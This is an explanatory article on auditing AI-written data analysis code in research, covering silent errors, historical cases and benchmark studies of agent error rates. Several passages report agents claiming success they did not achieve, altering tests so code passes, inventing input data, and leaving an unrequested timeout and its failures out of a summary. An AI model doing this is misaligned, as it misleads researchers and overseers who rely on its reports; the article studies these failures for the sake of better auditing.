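# Auditing data analysis code written by AI in scientific research

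## What it means to audit an analysis through its code

Most numbers in quantitative research come from computer programs. A researcher collects data and writes a script, a short program usually in R or Python, that turns the data into averages, estimates and graphs for a paper. Language models have been able to write usable scripts since about 2023, and newer systems also run them. Someone then has to decide whether the numbers are right. They can do a *result check*, which means judging the analysis by its output alone, or a *code audit*, which means judging it by reading, re-running or rewriting the code that produced the output.

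### From data file to published number

Analysis scripts of any length tend to go through the same stages. The script loads a data file and cleans it by turning text into numbers, settling on one spelling for each category and marking missing values as missing. (Many datasets store a missing age as 999, and a script that treats 999 as an age will include it in the average.) Next it filters the data, keeping only the rows the study is about. Often it merges two tables by a shared key, such as a patient number, and some types of merge drop rows that have no match in the other table. Then it fits a model, which can be anything from a mean to a regression with dozens of terms, and reports the result. Each stage works on the output of the previous one, so a row lost in the merge is missing from every later stage and leaves no visible gap in the paper's table.

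Careful researchers write down what these stages should do before they start the analysis. This *analysis plan* specifies which data, variables, models and exclusions they will use.

A chatbot writes code for the researcher to copy and run, while an agent can run code itself. *Ten simple rules for effective use of generative AI for code development* (King, Abowd and colleagues, 2026) defines an AI agent as a system that uses a language model to interpret instructions, choose tools and carry out a sequence of actions within set permissions. An *analysis agent* is a language model that writes data analysis code, runs it, reads the output and revises the code, with little or no human action between steps. This loop is well suited to removing crashes, because a crash produces an error message that the model can act on, but a mistake that produces no message gives the model no signal that something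 needs fixing. The *execution log* records everything the agent ran and what each run returned, including abandoned attempts. The final script may be only the last of many that the agent ran.

An agent's own account of its work is poor evidence that the work is sound. *Ten Simple Rules for AI-Assisted Coding in Science* (Bridgeford, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) warns that models tend to claim success when they have not solved the problem, and that agents sometimes alter the tests so that the code passes or insert made-up input values. In *AI-assisted coding*, written for The Transmitter, a neuroscientist describes asking the agent Claude Code to rewrite a brain-imaging tool to run on a Mac's graphics processor. The agent produced a working program and claimed that it used the graphics processor, but quick testing showed that it did not and that it was substantially slower than the old program.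 Both warnings come from researchers' experience with the tools, so they show that these failures happen but not how often.

### One dropped row

In an invented sleep study with ten participants, the plan is to report the mean hours of sleep among those aged 18 or older.

| Participant | Age | Hours of sleep |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 8.5 |
| 2 | 17 | 8.8 |
| 3 | 18 | 9.3 |
| 4 | 23 | 7.2 |
| 5 | 27 | 6.9 |
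| 6 | 31 | 7.4 |
| 7 | 38 | 6.6 |
| 8 | 44 | 7.0 |
| 9 | 52 | 6.8 |
| 10 | 61 | 6.4 |

Eight participants qualify, and their mean is 7.2 hours. If the script's filter mistakenly reads `age > 18` instead of `age >= 18`, it excludes participant 3, who is exactly 18, and the mean of the remaining seven is 6.9 hours.

The script finishes without a warning, and 6.9 is about what most people would guess for adults. But if the research question is whether adults average seven hours a night, the error reverses the answer. This is a *silent error*, a mistake that lets the code finish normally and return a plausible but wrong result. Programmers also use the term "semantic bug", which Buntz (2025) illustrates in *Software broke scientific reproducibility. AI hallucinations made it worse* with a script that drops every tenth row.

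Checking the result here means asking whether 6.9 is believable, and it is. A more thorough checker would also look at the sample size and might notice that it includes seven people instead of eight. That is feasible with ten rows, but with forty thousand, hardly anyone knows the right count in advance. A code audit instead compares the filter with the words "at least" in the plan.

In practice, people who check analyses ask both what the tool did and whether the result makes sense. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty, 2026) reports a survey in which running the code was the most common check. It also cites an earlier study of 22 professional analysts verifying AI-generated work, who started with the first question and turned to the second when something looked off. Nothing looks off in the sleep study, so the audit depends on how carefully the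 auditor examines what the tool did.

### What an auditor does

An audit can consist of any of four acts, and they are different enough to need separate names.

A *re-run* means executing the same code on the same data again. In the sleep study, it returns 6.9 a second time. This confirms that the published number came from this script and this file, which can't be assumed when an agent has revised the script a dozen times.

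In a *re-draw*, the auditor gives the AI the same request again and compares the new code and result with the first. Language models usually vary their output between attempts, so the second script might contain the correct filter and return 7.2. The auditor would then know that the two scripts disagree, but not yet which one is right.

In a *re-implementation*, a second author, human or machine, writes the analysis from scratch, using the specification but not seeing the first code. Unlike a re-draw, which can start from a vague request to an AI, a re-implementation has a different author and needs a specification precise enough for a stranger to follow.

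*Reading* means going through the code alongside the plan and stating what each line does. The reader looks for the faulty line directly, so they don't need a second number to compare with the first.

Sometimes the auditor can also compare the agent's code and numbers against a *reference analysis* that experts have already validated. Tests of AI systems can include one, but a researcher with a new question generally has none, because a validated analysis would largely have answered it already.

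### Four places where an analysis can fail

The wrong filter is only one kind of failure, and an audit does not bear equally on all of them. Staying with the sleep study:

1. The code crashes. The script asks for a column called `Age`, the file has `age`, and the program stops with an error. Everyone notices.
2. The code departs from the plan. The filter drops the 18-year-old whom the plan includes.
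3. The plan is wrong. The researchers wanted to know how much working adults sleep, but their plan takes in everyone from 18 upwards, including a 61-year-old who has retired. The code can carry out this plan perfectly.
4. The data are not what they seem. Some participants wrote down the time they spent in bed and not the time they slept. The column heading is "hours of sleep" either way, and no line of the script is at fault.

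Catching the wrong filter takes *programming literacy*, the ability to read code and say correctly what it does, and a plan to compare the code with. Catching the problems with the retired participant and the hours in bed takes *domain knowledge*, which means knowing the field and how the data were collected well enough to say what the code ought to do. Checking code against a plan can also take domain knowledge, because plans leave things out. If the sleep plan had specified only "adults", a reader would have to know whether the field counts an 18-year-old as an adult.

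### Two mistakes that reached print

These problems predate AI. Two well-known errors from earlier decades escaped their authors' notice before publication and were later discovered in quite different ways.

In 2010 the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff published *Growth in a Time of Debt*, which grouped post-war data from 20 advanced economies by level of public debt. The paper reported average growth of −0.1% a year where debt exceeded 90% of GDP, compared with 2.8% to 4.1% in the groups with less debt. Advocates of public spending cuts emphasized the finding, and Paul Ryan's 2013 budget plan in the US House of Representatives cited it.

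Thomas Herndon, a graduate student at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, repeatedly failed to reproduce Reinhart and Rogoff's result. The data on their website lacked the exact series, years and methods behind the paper, so he didn't have enough information to re-implement the analysis (Herndon, Ash and Pollin, 2013, *Does high public debt consistently stifle economic growth?*). Robert Pollin, one of his professors, at first assumed Herndon was wrong and, by his own account, pushed him for about a month before believing him (World Economic Forum, 2013, *A brief guide to the Reinhart-Rogoff discussion*). In April 2013 Reinhart and Rogoff shared their working spreadsheet. Its formulas averaged lines 30 to 44 instead of lines 30 to 49, which left out Australia, Austria, Belgium, Canada and Denmark.

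The formula error explains only a small part of the −0.1% figure, though people often overstate its effect. The World Economic Forum's guide, for example, attributes the figure to "a basic Excel error". In the breakdown by Herndon and colleagues, growth above the 90% line is 2.2% when all the data are included and every year of every country counts equally. The formula error alone lowers it to 1.9%. Two deliberate choices together lower it to 0.3%: leaving out some early post-war years for Australia, Canada and New Zealand, and giving each country the same weight whether it contributed nineteen years or one. Adding the formula error to those choices lowers it to 0.0%, and a miscopied number for New Zealand brings it to −0.1%.

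Reinhart and Rogoff, in *Debt and growth*, accept that their critics "correctly identified a spreadsheet coding error". In *Reinhart and Rogoff Respond to Criticism*, they deny that the error significantly affected the paper's central message. They conceded that the spreadsheet departed from the planned analysis, but did not concede the dispute it also revealed about the plan itself.

Geoffrey Chang's error lasted longer. Between 2001 and 2005, his group at the Scripps Research Institute published five papers on the three-dimensional structures of MsbA and EmrE, bacterial transport proteins of a kind involved in drug resistance. The group used X-ray crystallography, in which a protein crystal scatters X-rays into a pattern of spots and software uses the spots to compute a map of the molecule. Some spots come in pairs that differ slightly in brightness, and the sign of the difference helps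 to distinguish the molecule from its mirror image. *Retraction for Ma and Chang* (Ma and Chang, 2007) reports that a program written in the laboratory reversed that sign. The group then built its models into mirror-image maps.

*Analysis of errors in the structure determination of MsbA* (2009) tests the mistake by reversing the sign in sound data from two other proteins. The usual quality statistics from standard software barely changed. For one protein, a key measure of success was 73.5% with the correct data and 73.6% with the reversed data. The mistake would still have been hard to miss in a sharp map, because a normal protein does not fit into a mirror-image outline, but Chang's first dataset was so coarse that it is very difficult to see which way the protein's helices turn.

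The first model fitted the data poorly, but the group attributed this to disorder in the crystal and switched to a more flexible fitting method, which improved the score. Christopher Higgins, who studied the same family of proteins outside the group, had doubts early on. He told Gawrylewski, in *Retractions unsettle structural bio*, that he and his colleagues "knew it was wrong, but couldn't prove why". Proof came in September 2006, when Roger Dawson and Kasper Locher published a well-resolved structure of a related protein that did not agree with Chang's. Chang blamed about ten lines of the program. "I didn't question it then," he said. Other work had cited the five papers 729 times by the time they were retracted.

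Herndon found the formula by opening the file that contained it. In Chang's case, a rival measurement first showed that the result was wrong, and the cause was found in the code afterwards. The 2009 investigation had no access to the source code, so even then an outside reader could not have checked those ten lines.

### The argument for code audits

The case for auditing AI-written analyses through their code, instead of trusting a result check, rests on three premises:

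1. Some errors leave the output looking normal.
2. Those errors show in the code, or when someone repeats the analysis.
3. Someone available can find them at a cost worth paying.

The argument needs all of its premises. If wrong results always looked wrong, checking the results would be enough. The second premise can fail even where the first holds. If a column labelled "hours of sleep" actually contains hours in bed, the code doesn't show the error, and every re-run returns the same number. As for the third premise, Herndon's audit took a persistent student, the cooperation of the original authors and one spreadsheet that a person could inspect, whereas an agent can produce many scripts in the time that audit took.

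A researcher who writes an analysis by hand has to think about each line at least once. With an AI assistant, the researcher goes from generating code to reading and reviewing it, as the article in The Transmitter puts it, so any understanding of the script has to come from someone who did not write it.

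## Errors that leave the code running and the result plausible

In the sleep study, the wrong filter caused a silent error, meaning that the script finished normally and returned a believable number, but not the one a correct script for the same plan would have returned. *Fail Loudly* (2026), which presents a system for running AI data analyses, defines silent errors in nearly the same way and reports that 405 of 580 runs that scored zero across three benchmarks failed this way.

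Plausibility is a matter of degree. Anyone would question an average age of 0.0, but hardly anyone would question 6.9 hours of sleep. A specialist would question some results between these extremes that a newcomer would accept, so one reader may miss a mistake that is obvious to another.

### Why agents leave silent errors behind

An analysis agent revises its script in response to error messages, so mistakes that produce no message tend to survive. A script can run without any error message and still not answer the research question.

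*Coding Agents doing Science... not well*, a post on the blog Marginally Interesting about using an agent for data science, attributes such errors to training aimed at software work, where "having no error messages means you were successful". This is one practitioner's guess, but the post also describes an incident that fits it. An agent put an unrequested 30-second limit on a simulation, and 9 of 20 cases ran out of time. The agent left this out of its summary.

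Defensive code, which checks whether a column exists or catches the error and carries on, can hide a mistake that would otherwise crash the script. In a test that *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?* (2025) describes, a model wrote code for a column named `age`, but the file's column was named `AGE_YRS`. Because the code was defensive, the script kept running and returned an average age of 0.0. The model then read the output, checked the column names and corrected the script. The correction depended on the average being impossible. If the defensive code had filled in 40 for every missing age, the average would have looked plausible.

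Agents often report a number even after an explicit warning about it. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) tested agents that received faulty data from online services. When a consistency check warned the agent that a count had failed, the agent still reported that count in 64.4% of runs. A short prompt that allowed the answer "cannot be determined" cut wrong answers after a warning from 70.1% to 18.2%, although the effect varied widely between models. This suggests that much of the problem came from the agents' tendency to give some number, which a plain instruction could partly change.

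### An eye study with a known answer

In *Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent*, Wu, Fu and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 a dataset with a published analysis, so they could compare every script and number with a reference. The data come from Moorfields Eye Hospital in London and cover 7,802 eyes with neovascular age-related macular degeneration, a disease in which abnormal blood vessels damage central vision. Doctors treat it with repeated injections into the eye. The documentation for a public copy of the dataset, eyedata's *Twelve years neovascular AMD survival data*, lists variables including days since treatment began, the drug, whether the patient received an injection at the appointment, and a vision score that counts letters on a standard chart.

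The 27 runs covered three modes and three levels of instruction, with each combination repeated three times in separate sessions. Chat mode works by conversation and can't run scripts by itself, so strictly speaking it is not an analysis agent. Code mode writes and runs scripts, and Cowork mode does the same with more freedom, including the choice of programming language. In nine runs, Claude only proposed research questions. In nine *own-plan* runs, it received three outcomes, wrote an analysis plan and carried it out. In nine *given-plan* runs, it received a plan that the investigators had drafted from the original paper. One given-plan run failed completely, which left 17 finished analyses.

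The original study, *Insights from survival analyses during 12 years of anti-VEGF therapy* (Fu et al., 2020), used survival analysis, a family of methods for studying the time until an event. The name comes from research on deaths, but the event can be a welcome one, such as an eye reaching 70 letters. Some eyes have not reached 70 letters by the time their records end, which complicates the analysis.

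Suppose five eyes start treatment. Three reach 70 letters, after 6, 12 and 24 months. One patient moves away after 18 months with the eye still below 70, and the last eye is still below 70 when the study ends after 36 months. The three successes took 14 months on average, but this figure is too optimistic because it ignores the eyes that had not succeeded. The *Kaplan–Meier* method moves from one success to the next and multiplies the shares of observed eyes that remain below 70. The estimated share still below 70 is 4/5, or 80%, after 6 months and 80% × 3/4 = 60% after 12 months. The patient who moved away then drops out of the count, so the estimate after 24 months is 60% × 1/2 = 30%. The median is therefore 24 months, when the estimate first falls below half.

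To find out which eyes improve sooner, researchers often use a *Cox model*:

$$h(t \mid x) = h_0(t)\, e^{\beta_1 x_1 + \dots + \beta_k x_k}$$

Here $h$ is the hazard, the rate at which eyes still below 70 letters reach that mark at time $t$. The baseline rate $h_0(t)$ is the same for every eye, and the *covariates* $x_1$ to $x_k$ are characteristics such as age or vision at the start. $e^{\beta}$ is the *hazard ratio*. In the reference analysis, the hazard ratio for starting vision is 1.434 per five letters, so an eye starting five letters better reaches 70 letters at 1.434 times the rate of an otherwise similar eye.

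The *concordance* is the share of comparable pairs of eyes in which the model correctly picks the eye that reached the outcome first. Random guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1. The reference value is 0.749.

### 184 missing eyes

The reference analysis of the time to reach 70 letters includes 5,978 eyes. All six own-plan runs in Chat and Code modes included only 5,794, as did one of the three in Cowork mode. Wu and colleagues traced the shortfall in the six Chat and Code runs to a strict inequality where the reference has a non-strict one, the same error as writing `>` for `>=` in the sleep study. The main text of their article doesn't name the variable.

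Leaving out the 184 eyes changed the count but little else in the output. The median time to 70 letters was 2.03 or 2.04 years in every finished run, with or without them. Five of the six Chat and Code runs reported the reference concordance of 0.749, and the sixth crashed. Checking the median and concordance against the published values would therefore not have revealed the error. The only clue was a count of 5,794 instead of 5,978, which a reader who didn't know the correct count would have had no reason to suspect.

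The error is one comparison operator in the script, and a reader needs a plan that states whether the boundary value counts to recognise it. The runs that were given a plan had explicit criteria, and nearly all of them reached 5,978. The article's text states that every finished run in this group did, but its table lists 5,809 for one Cowork run.

The mistake barely changed the estimates here, but in the sleep study the same mistake reversed the answer. Nobody can tell from the output alone whether the effect was small or large enough to reverse the answer.

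Separate sessions produced the same wrong count, so repeating the request in the same mode would not have revealed the error. When Wu and colleagues questioned the model in sessions without any files, it gave the published figure of 5,978, possibly with the help of web search, but the reports still used the 5,794 that the code had returned.

Runs can also agree with each other but disagree with the original paper. For the time that eyes stayed at 70 letters or better, the runs consistently gave a median of 0.54 years, while the abstract by Fu and colleagues gives 1.1 years. The two figures may rest on different definitions of when that period starts or ends, but the runs' consistency isn't enough to tell whether they do.

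### A variable that the plan ruled out

In the given-plan runs, the agent worked from a plan with instructions to leave the number of injections out of the Cox formula and the reason for doing so. Because some characteristics change during treatment, the plan also included instructions for splitting each eye's follow-up into intervals, with one row per interval containing the values that applied at the time. Wu and colleagues report that every run that arranged the data this way still put the injection count into the formula.

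Their explanation is that language models reproduce observable patterns more reliably than deliberate omissions. The study doesn't test this directly, but the errors are consistent with it, because the agent copied the data structure from the plan and missed the instruction to leave something out.

The number of injections that an eye has received depends partly on how long treatment has lasted and how the eye is doing. Adding it to the formula can therefore change the estimated effect of starting vision. In the eight finished given-plan runs, it seems to have done so about half the time:

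| Analysis | Hazard ratio for starting vision, per five letters |
|---|---|
| Reference | 1.434 |
| Chat 1 | 1.260 |
| Chat 2 | 1.219 |
| Chat 3 | about 1.430 |
| Code 1 | 1.264 |
| Code 2 | 1.436 |
| Code 3 | about 1.430 |
| Cowork 1 | 1.433 |
| Cowork 2 | 1.261 |

Four estimates are close to the reference and four are 12% to 15% too low. (Cowork 2 also had a problem with its intervals.) Without the reference, 1.26 looks as reasonable as 1.43, because both mean that better starting vision helps. Even with the reference, checking the results would still pass four scripts whose formula departs from the plan. The departure is much easier to find in the code, because a Cox formula lists its covariates and a reader can check them against the plan.

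The article is somewhat inconsistent about this variable, though. According to its text and the reference row of its table, the formula should exclude the injection count, but a footnote to the same table calls the count a "required variable" that the agents failed to treat as changing over time. Fu and colleagues also report a hazard ratio of 1.123 for the number of injections, so at least one of the original models apparently contained it. The safest reading is that the scripts departed from the plan the agent received, whatever the best model for these data would be.

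The hazard ratio that looks furthest from the reference is harmless. Five own-plan runs reported 1.075 for starting vision because they measured the effect per letter instead of per five letters. Hazard ratios multiply, so the effect of five letters is $1.075^5 \approx 1.44$. The effect is the same, but somebody has to convert the number before publication because clinicians conventionally use the five-letter scale. A checker with the published figure in mind might well question 1.075 and accept 1.26. Reading the code settles the matter quickly, because it shows whether the script divided the letter score by five.

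### A better score from too many rows

The Cowork 2 run used Python, although the reference script is in R. It split the eyes' follow-up into 83,088 intervals, compared with 35,949 in the reference, and its concordance was 0.867 instead of 0.749.

A higher concordance means that the model ranks eyes better, so most researchers would be pleased to see it. Wu and colleagues describe the error as undetectable from the model output alone. They recommend checking the row count in the execution log, but even that is little help without a reference count to compare it with. The full dataset contains 118,255 clinic visits, so 83,088 intervals is a plausible number.

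Extra intervals alone shouldn't change the result, because a correctly fitted Cox model gives the same estimates whether one row covers two months or two rows with the same values cover a month each. Wu and colleagues attribute the inflated score to over-splitting and to differences between the two languages' software libraries, without going through the calculation. The script may have treated each interval as a separate eye and so compared the wrong pairs.

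This makes the error much harder to find by reading the code than a wrong comparison sign. Each line that creates the intervals may look reasonable, and the mistake may lie in what a library function assumes about its input. To find it, the reader has to know what one row represents at each stage. An auditor who can't follow the library can still print all the intervals for a single eye and compare them with that eye's visits.

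### Results that an expert would question

The same run made a more visible error in its analysis of how long eyes kept a score of at least 70 letters. In this analysis, the event is the loss of good vision, so a hazard ratio above one means that eyes lose it sooner. The run's hazard ratio for starting vision was in the wrong direction. The agent reported that better starting vision was "paradoxically associated with shorter duration" of good vision, without treating this as a warning, and the write-up included a confident clinical conclusion.

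Wu and colleagues' claim that nobody could detect such misleading text without expert code review seems too strong. An ophthalmologist would expect eyes that start with better vision to keep it for longer, and the write-up describes the opposite finding as paradoxical. The article's remedies also include checking whether effects point in a biologically plausible direction, which is a check of the results rather than the code. But some surprising findings are true, so the ophthalmologist couldn't tell from the output alone whether this one came from the patients or the script.

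The written summary can also be wrong when the main estimates look sound. Another Cowork run, this time with its own plan, reported a hazard ratio of 1.427 for starting vision, close to the reference. Its summary described the drug aflibercept as superior for reaching 70 letters, although the reference analysis found no drug effect on that outcome. Checking a claim like this means comparing the sentence with the execution log, as well as the code with the plan.

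Wu and colleagues found that in nearly all runs, the results text accurately repeated what the code had returned. In one of these runs, the text repeated the size of a cohort that the code had defined incorrectly. A reader who checked only for invented numbers would have approved that run.

A case from genetics shows how much the experience of the person reading the code matters. *REDAC* (De Filippis, Sahu and colleagues, 2025) describes a chatbot for RNA sequencing, which measures how active each gene is in a sample. Researchers typically use this method to find genes whose activity differs between two groups. When the chatbot's developers let the language model Llama write the analysis code freely, it often wrote `model.matrix(~0+groupsubset)` instead of the correct `model.matrix(~1+groupsubset)`.

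With `~1`, one model coefficient is the difference between the groups, so testing whether it is zero tests whether the groups differ. With `~0`, each coefficient is the level of activity in one group. The same test then shows only that this level is not zero, so every gene in the data appeared to differ significantly between the groups.

An experienced analyst would distrust a list that contained every gene, but beginners, who are among the chatbot's intended users, might not. Spotting a `0` isn't enough to identify the faulty line, because `~0` is correct when a later line subtracts one group from the other, so anyone checking the code has to see how the test uses the coefficients.

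### Good plans did not protect the code

The nine own-plan runs offer no evidence that detailed plans reliably lead to correct scripts, so they give an auditor no reason to approve the plan and skip reading the code. The plan from Chat 1 was the most precise about method. It specified the five-letter scale and excluded the injection count from the formula. The script instead entered vision as a set of categories and crashed. The agent then corrected the script and ran it again, and the summary reported only the second run.

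The own-plan run Cowork 2 had the most detailed plan overall, and that plan ruled out the injection count. Its script included the count anyway and returned a hazard ratio of 1.329 and a concordance of 0.668. Cowork 1 had the least specific plan but still found the right 5,978 eyes and returned a hazard ratio of 1.427.

The nine plans show that a good plan can come with a bad script, but they are too few to show that planning and coding are unrelated. Wu and colleagues claim only that the two did not vary together in this small sample. A precise plan is still worth having because it gives an auditor something to compare the code with, and explicit criteria largely fixed the problem of the missing eyes.

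The study also covers only one dataset and one model, with three repeats of each combination. Researchers had already cleaned the data by hand, so the agent had few opportunities to misread a missing-value code or treat two spellings as two categories. Messier data could well produce more errors. The methods section says that, for the own-plan runs, a researcher reviewed the lines of a script when its numbers deviated from the reference, so a mistake that didn't change the numbers could have escaped attention. The study is good evidence that these errors occur and of what they look like, but weak evidence of how common they are elsewhere.

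### Invented inputs and leaked answers

Since the eye data were clean and loaded properly, the study has little to show about what happens when the input fails. Bridgeford and colleagues warn that agents sometimes insert made-up input values, and a few lines of defensive code are enough to do it. In this invented example, the script is supposed to read a file of clinic visits:

```python
try:
    visits = pd.read_csv("visits.csv")
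except FileNotFoundError:
    visits = make_example_data()
```

If the file has moved, the script analyses made-up visits. The results will probably look plausible, because example data is made to resemble real data. Re-running the script on a computer that has the file would return a different number, but re-running it on one without the file could reproduce the false result. Anyone can see the problem by reading the last line, even if they know nothing about eyes.

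*When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) documents an incident of this kind, though in a system that wrote news digests, not in data analysis. A logging bug saved a web server's error page where the system expected content. The language model that received the page wrote an industry analysis about a supposed crisis at the AI company Hugging Face, and the system sent it to the user as a routine digest. The paper calls this behaviour "fail-plausible".

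The incident is harder to audit than the example above. The model invented the crisis while writing text, so an auditor can't trace the invention to a line of code. Reading the code could have revealed the logging bug, but only the saved error page showed that the analysis wasn't based on any facts. When a language model passes data from one step to the next, an auditor has to check the input the model received.

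Real data can also end up in the wrong part of the analysis. Researchers normally train a predictive model on some of the data and test it on the rest to measure how well it predicts data it wasn't trained on. If information from the test data gets into the training, an error called *leakage*, the model appears to predict better than it really does.

With the eye data, this could happen if a script assigned visits at random to the training and test sets. Visits by the same patient would then end up in both sets, and the model could do well by recognising patients instead of learning about the disease. The script would finish normally and report a high accuracy. To prevent this, it would have to put all of a patient's visits in the same set. A reader can find the line that makes the split, but has to know that rows from the same patient belong together to see the error.

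Leakage is an old problem. Marginally Interesting mentions analysts discovering just before a deadline that a subtle bug in the preparation code lets training data spill into the validation data. The post also describes a variable that was missing 20% of the time, where the code ignored the incomplete rows and the accuracy improved as a result. Both examples show that experienced analysts can miss these mistakes when the result is good, but because they come from human data work, they don't show whether agents make such mistakes more or less often than people do.

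### Steps that nobody wrote

Wu and colleagues classify errors as arising in the plan, between the plan and the analysis, between the script and the reported numbers, or between the script and the narrative. An auditor can also classify them by what they leave in the code. The missing eyes come from a wrong character, and the injection count is an extra term. Invented data come from a line that creates them and leakage from a line that splits the data badly, but a missing step leaves no line.

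*Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents* (2026) gives the hypothetical example of an agent that queries the right database but omits a required exclusion. The agent's explanation may even list trial accounts as excluded when the query included them. Reading the script from top to bottom can miss this error because every line in it may be correct. The auditor has to start from the plan and look for the line that carries out each exclusion.

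That method works only for steps that the plan mentions. Cox models assume that a hazard ratio stays the same over time. If starting vision matters a lot in the first year of treatment and little in the fifth, a single hazard ratio hides the change. Wu and colleagues applied standard tests of this assumption to the reference models and found that several key variables violated it. None of the 27 original runs had tested the assumption, although one run's written plan mentioned it.

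The agent was able to run such tests. When the researchers explicitly asked for diagnostics in a follow-up, it performed them in 17 of 18 runs. In the original runs, nobody had asked for the tests, and omitting them caused no error message.

Comparing the agent's scripts with the reference analysis would not have exposed every omission either. Neither the scripts nor the reference analysis's original R code adjusted for the dependence between rows from the same patient.

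Overall, these examples support Premise 1 of the argument for code audits, that some errors leave the output looking normal. A reader without the reference to compare against had no reason to doubt 5,794 eyes, a hazard ratio of 1.26 or a concordance of 0.867. The reversed effect and the list of every gene are weaker support, because a specialist would have questioned them.

Someone can detect an omitted step only if they already know that it belongs in the analysis, either from the plan or from their own knowledge of the method and the field. A person who re-implements an incomplete plan can leave out the same test as the agent, and the two results will then agree. Premise 2, that such errors show in the code or when someone repeats the analysis, therefore does not always hold for omissions.

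## How often AI-written analysis code is wrong

Studies much larger than the eye study have found error rates in AI-written analyses ranging from about one in seven to more than two in three. Much of this variation arises because the studies use different denominators.

### Three rates from the same runs

A published error rate can be the share of tasks an agent fails, the share of those failures that are silent, or the share of delivered results that are wrong. A researcher who has a result needs the last rate, because they already know the script ran.

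*Fail Loudly* gives enough counts to work out all three. It audits DS-STAR, an analysis agent that repeatedly checks its own plan and code as it works. In a September 2026 study, DS-STAR ran on the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash and attempted 1,054 tasks from three benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with known answers. KramaBench has 104 tasks that often require finding the right files in a large mixed collection, DA-Code has 500 general data science tasks, and DABStep has 450 tasks on financial data.

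DS-STAR scored zero on 580 tasks, and 405 of those zeros were silent errors. It delivered nothing in 84 runs and delivered output in the other 970.

| Question | Count | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| How many tasks scored zero? | 580 of 1,054 | 55.0% |
| How many of the zero scores were silent errors? | 405 of 580 | 69.8% |
| How many delivered results were silently wrong? | 405 of 970 | 41.8% |

The 69.8% figure overstates the chance that a delivered result is wrong by 28 percentage points. The 41.8% figure still leaves out analyses that were partly wrong but earned partial credit, because the audit looked only at runs that scored zero.

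The silent errors in the audit fell into five types. The most common was wrong scope or selection, where the code analysed the wrong part of the data. It affected 17.6% of delivered results. Wrong transformations affected 12.4%, while wrong calculations, wrong outputs and fabricated or unsupported data together affected 11.8%. Nearly three quarters of the silent errors therefore concerned which data the script used or how it rearranged them. A reader can check those steps against a plan without knowing advanced statistics.

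In the paper's example of a wrong transformation, an agent had to place two top-five rankings side by side. It merged them without specifying which rows belonged together, so the script paired every row of one ranking with every row of the other and produced 25 rows. Someone who opened the table would probably notice, but if the next step had averaged a column, the only sign of the error would have been a slightly odd number. In another example, a merge ran normally but lost a year of data.

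The average also depends heavily on the mix of tasks. DS-STAR answered 86.1% of DABStep's easy questions correctly but only 22.8% of the hard ones, which make up 84% of the benchmark. A researcher who mostly asks for simple summaries would see a much lower error rate than the average.

### Official statistics under four conditions

The information an agent has about the data can matter as much as the difficulty of the question. In *Can Coding Agents Reproduce Official Statistics?*, Necula (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 5 thirty requests for figures from Eurostat, the statistical office of the European Union, such as gaps between women's and men's unemployment rates. Each request named the dataset, and the model had to write a Python program that fetched the data and calculated the answer.

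Necula ran every request three times under each of four conditions, finishing on 2 September 2026:

- **Task only.** The model received the request, the name of the dataset and the required output format, and had one attempt.
- **Metadata.** It also received a card that explained the dataset's codes and units, and again had one attempt.
- **Metadata with diagnosed repair.** It had up to three attempts, and after a failed one it received a description of what had gone wrong.
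- **Metadata with fresh attempts.** It had up to three attempts, but after a failed one it simply received the original request again.

An attempt failed if a safety checker rejected the program, the program crashed, or its output did not follow the required format. A wrong number in the required format did not trigger another attempt.

| Condition | Programs that ran | Exactly correct | Silent errors among programs that ran |
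|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | 71 of 90 | 25 of 90 | 46 of 71 (64.8%) |
| Metadata | 69 of 90 | 46 of 90 | 23 of 69 (33.3%) |
| Metadata with diagnosed repair | 90 of 90 | 69 of 90 | 21 of 90 (23.3%) |
| Metadata with fresh attempts | 87 of 90 | 69 of 90 | 18 of 87 (20.7%) |

The metadata card roughly halved the silent-error rate. Wrong filters, meaning the program selected the wrong categories from the dataset, accounted for 39 of the 46 silent errors without the card but only four with it. Most of the remaining errors involved the shape of the result (ten of 23 with the card alone, nine of 21 with diagnosed repair) or its unit (seven and six, respectively). An easy unit error to make is confusing percent with percentage points. A rise in unemployment from 5% to 6% is an increase of one percentage point but of 20 percent, and both numbers look reasonable in a table.

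Necula counts an output as a silent error if it is in the required format but its content is wrong in some respect. This definition is broader than "plausible but wrong" because it includes errors a user would notice, such as getting a series after asking for one figure. The rates of errors that would fool a reader are therefore probably somewhat lower.

Telling the model what had gone wrong did not produce more correct answers than having it make a fresh attempt. Both conditions reached 69 correct answers out of 90. With diagnostics, 20 runs needed another attempt and 14 of them ended correctly. With fresh attempts, 15 runs needed one and 10 ended correctly. The 95% interval for the difference between conditions runs from −12.2 to 13.3 percentage points, so a moderate effect in either direction is still possible. The diagnostics were deliberately limited to crashes, rejected code and formatting,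 so the experiment doesn't show what feedback about the meaning of the result would do.

Extra attempts mainly turned visible failures into correct answers, and they left the number of silent errors almost unchanged, at 23 without them and 21 or 18 with them. They also created a few. All 20 repaired programs ran in the end, but six of them returned a wrong answer, so in those six runs a failure that anyone could see became one that was much harder to see. (Part of the gain from retrying also comes from the benchmark's own rules. Of the 44 failures in the metadata condition, 15 were programs that the safety checker rejected for importing a standard Python module.)

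The share of failures that are silent is a poor measure of progress because it can rise even as the agent becomes much more reliable. In the task-only condition, 46 of 65 failures (71%) were silent. With diagnosed repair, there were only 21 failures, but all of them (100%) were silent.

### Errors carried through a long analysis

The Eurostat requests were independent of each other, but researchers usually build one result on another. In *LongDS-Bench*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested agents on this kind of work with 2,225 requests across 68 analyses, adapted from public notebooks on Kaggle, a website for data science competitions. In a 36-request analysis of Netflix markets, for instance, one request temporarily changes the cutoff for film length, and a later one requires the scores from before a penalty was applied. The agent has to keep track of which version applies to each request.

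All five models came from the first half of 2026. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest average accuracy, at 48.45%, followed by GPT-5.4 with 43.50%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with 41.56%, Kimi K2.6 with 39.72% and DeepSeek-V4-Pro with 31.97%. Accuracy fell by nearly 47 percentage points from the first tenth of an analysis to the last.

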